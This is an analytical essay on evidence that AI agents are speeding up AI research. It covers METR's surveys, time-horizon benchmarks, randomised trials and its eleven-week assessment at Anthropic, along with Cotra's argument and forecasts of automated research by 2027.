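In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they were doing more of every kind of work, especially giving technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

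OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but the company also had much more compute.

### When people become the bottleneck

If AI writes code faster than people can review it, review limits how much code a company can use. Suppose an engineer used to spend six hours a day writing 300 lines and two hours reviewing 300 lines by a colleague. Once AI does all the writing, the engineer can review for eight hours and approve 1,200 lines, four times as many. To get eight times as many lines approved, the engineer would have to review each line in half the time or leave half the lines to an AI reviewer.

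Quick reviews miss more mistakes, and Anthropic's AI reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. But that reviewer may improve, and Anthropic reports that staff have to correct Claude less often than they did a year ago. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so some that were counted as successes may contain mistakes that neither copy noticed.

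OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time. Choosing research directions could become a bottleneck, like code review, because agents can test ideas faster than people can decide which results to believe.

### Surveys, time horizons and trials

People's estimates also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them work three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The two measures can differ because finishing a minor task faster adds little to the total value of someone's work.

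METR had already criticised how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey. METR found that the survey was too small, offered too few answer options and gave little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

Benchmarks test models directly instead of relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

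A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a researcher for 27 hours, because it fails half of the tasks of that length and someone has to identify the failures. METR's tasks also have answers that it can check, which much research lacks.

A randomised trial could, in principle, measure the gain directly. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the people AI helped most.

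METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This figure is the gain from switching models on one well-defined task, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

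### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

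The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The comparison included unreleased models, which Anthropic's staff may use for months before outsiders know about them.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
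| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including secret evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

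METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

The scores may also reflect a single jump plus a smaller lasting acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits well. If the old pace was 15 points a year, METR's main estimate implies about 29 points a year now. A jump of 4.5 points plus steady growth of 24.5 points a year would give the same total in the first year, but only 24.5 points in the second.

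Progress could speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added about 80% of the original pace and other factors about 20%.

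In an interview with METR, reported by Brinsa, one researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people now try far more with AI's help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

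METR's access still gave the public information it could not have learned from Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

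### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the secret evidence. The argument runs through the chain from code to capability in reverse:

1. Assume that Anthropic's capabilities are growing twice as fast as before, and that AI is the main reason.
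2. Assume that capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that training compute is growing no faster than before. Algorithms must then supply all the extra growth. If both used to triple every year, algorithms now have to supply three triplings instead of one. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
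3. Assume that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so research labour has to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
4. Assume that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so AI has to help more every month just to keep up the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the gain in labour may have to be about tenfold.

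A tenfold speedup here means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking. This speeds up research more than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher, because people in a large team duplicate work and wait for one another.

Cotra notes that the result is close to what Anthropic's staff say. They estimated in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. The match also depends on the assumptions, which change the result a lot. The table shows the gain in labour at step 3, before any allowance for harder ideas.

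| Assumptions | Algorithmic progress | Gain in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth doubles, with Cotra's other assumptions | 3 times as fast | 9 times |
| Same, but labour matters slightly more than compute (exponents of 0.55 and 0.45) | 3 times | 7.4 times |
| Same as the first row, but experiment compute rises above its trend as much as labour | 3 times | 3 times |
| Same as the first row, but capability growth is only 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

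The third row may be close to what happened. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for extra experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

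AI may still have caused the extra spending by making experiments more worthwhile. If so, further acceleration would depend on buying more chips or taking them from other uses, and would be harder to sustain than a gain from software alone.

### Will AI replace AI researchers in 2027?

METR's report led many people to expect faster progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The pace METR found is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. Mowshowitz writes that naively extrapolating puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, unless the estimates are wrong, bottlenecks appear or the companies stop. Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation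 implies superintelligence within a year.

Both extrapolations start from METR's estimate for one company, so if that estimate is too high, both are probably wrong. In May, six months before METR's report, Clark (2026) used public information to make a less extreme forecast in *Automating AI Research*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

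Another method is to extrapolate the growth in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, which was 26% in September. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by Benjamin Todd that this trend would lead to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. An AI that leads 90% of research tasks might still depend on people for the decisions that determine whether those tasks are worth doing.

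One objection is that self-reported speedups tend to be too high. This weakens the fourfold and twelvefold figures, but METR's estimate of doubled progress comes mostly from other evidence. A stronger objection is that benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. If it doesn't, AI could get better at optimising code for years without learning to run a research programme.

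People still choose the research problems. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Tests of research taste suggest that models are getting better at choosing experiments, but mostly when someone else has set the goal. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because Anthropic redacted the details, outsiders can't tell how closely METR could look.

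Full automation in 2027 seems possible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one company and one year. A one-time doubling in the pace of progress can look the same at first as one that leads to further acceleration. Anthropic's models should gain about another 29 points on the index by October 2027 if progress stays at its new pace, and considerably more if it compounds. The difference may be hard to see, because METR reports that the models are already approaching the highest possible scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Capability growth is also a lagging measure, as METR (2026) points out, so any further acceleration would show up only after the company had built the models.
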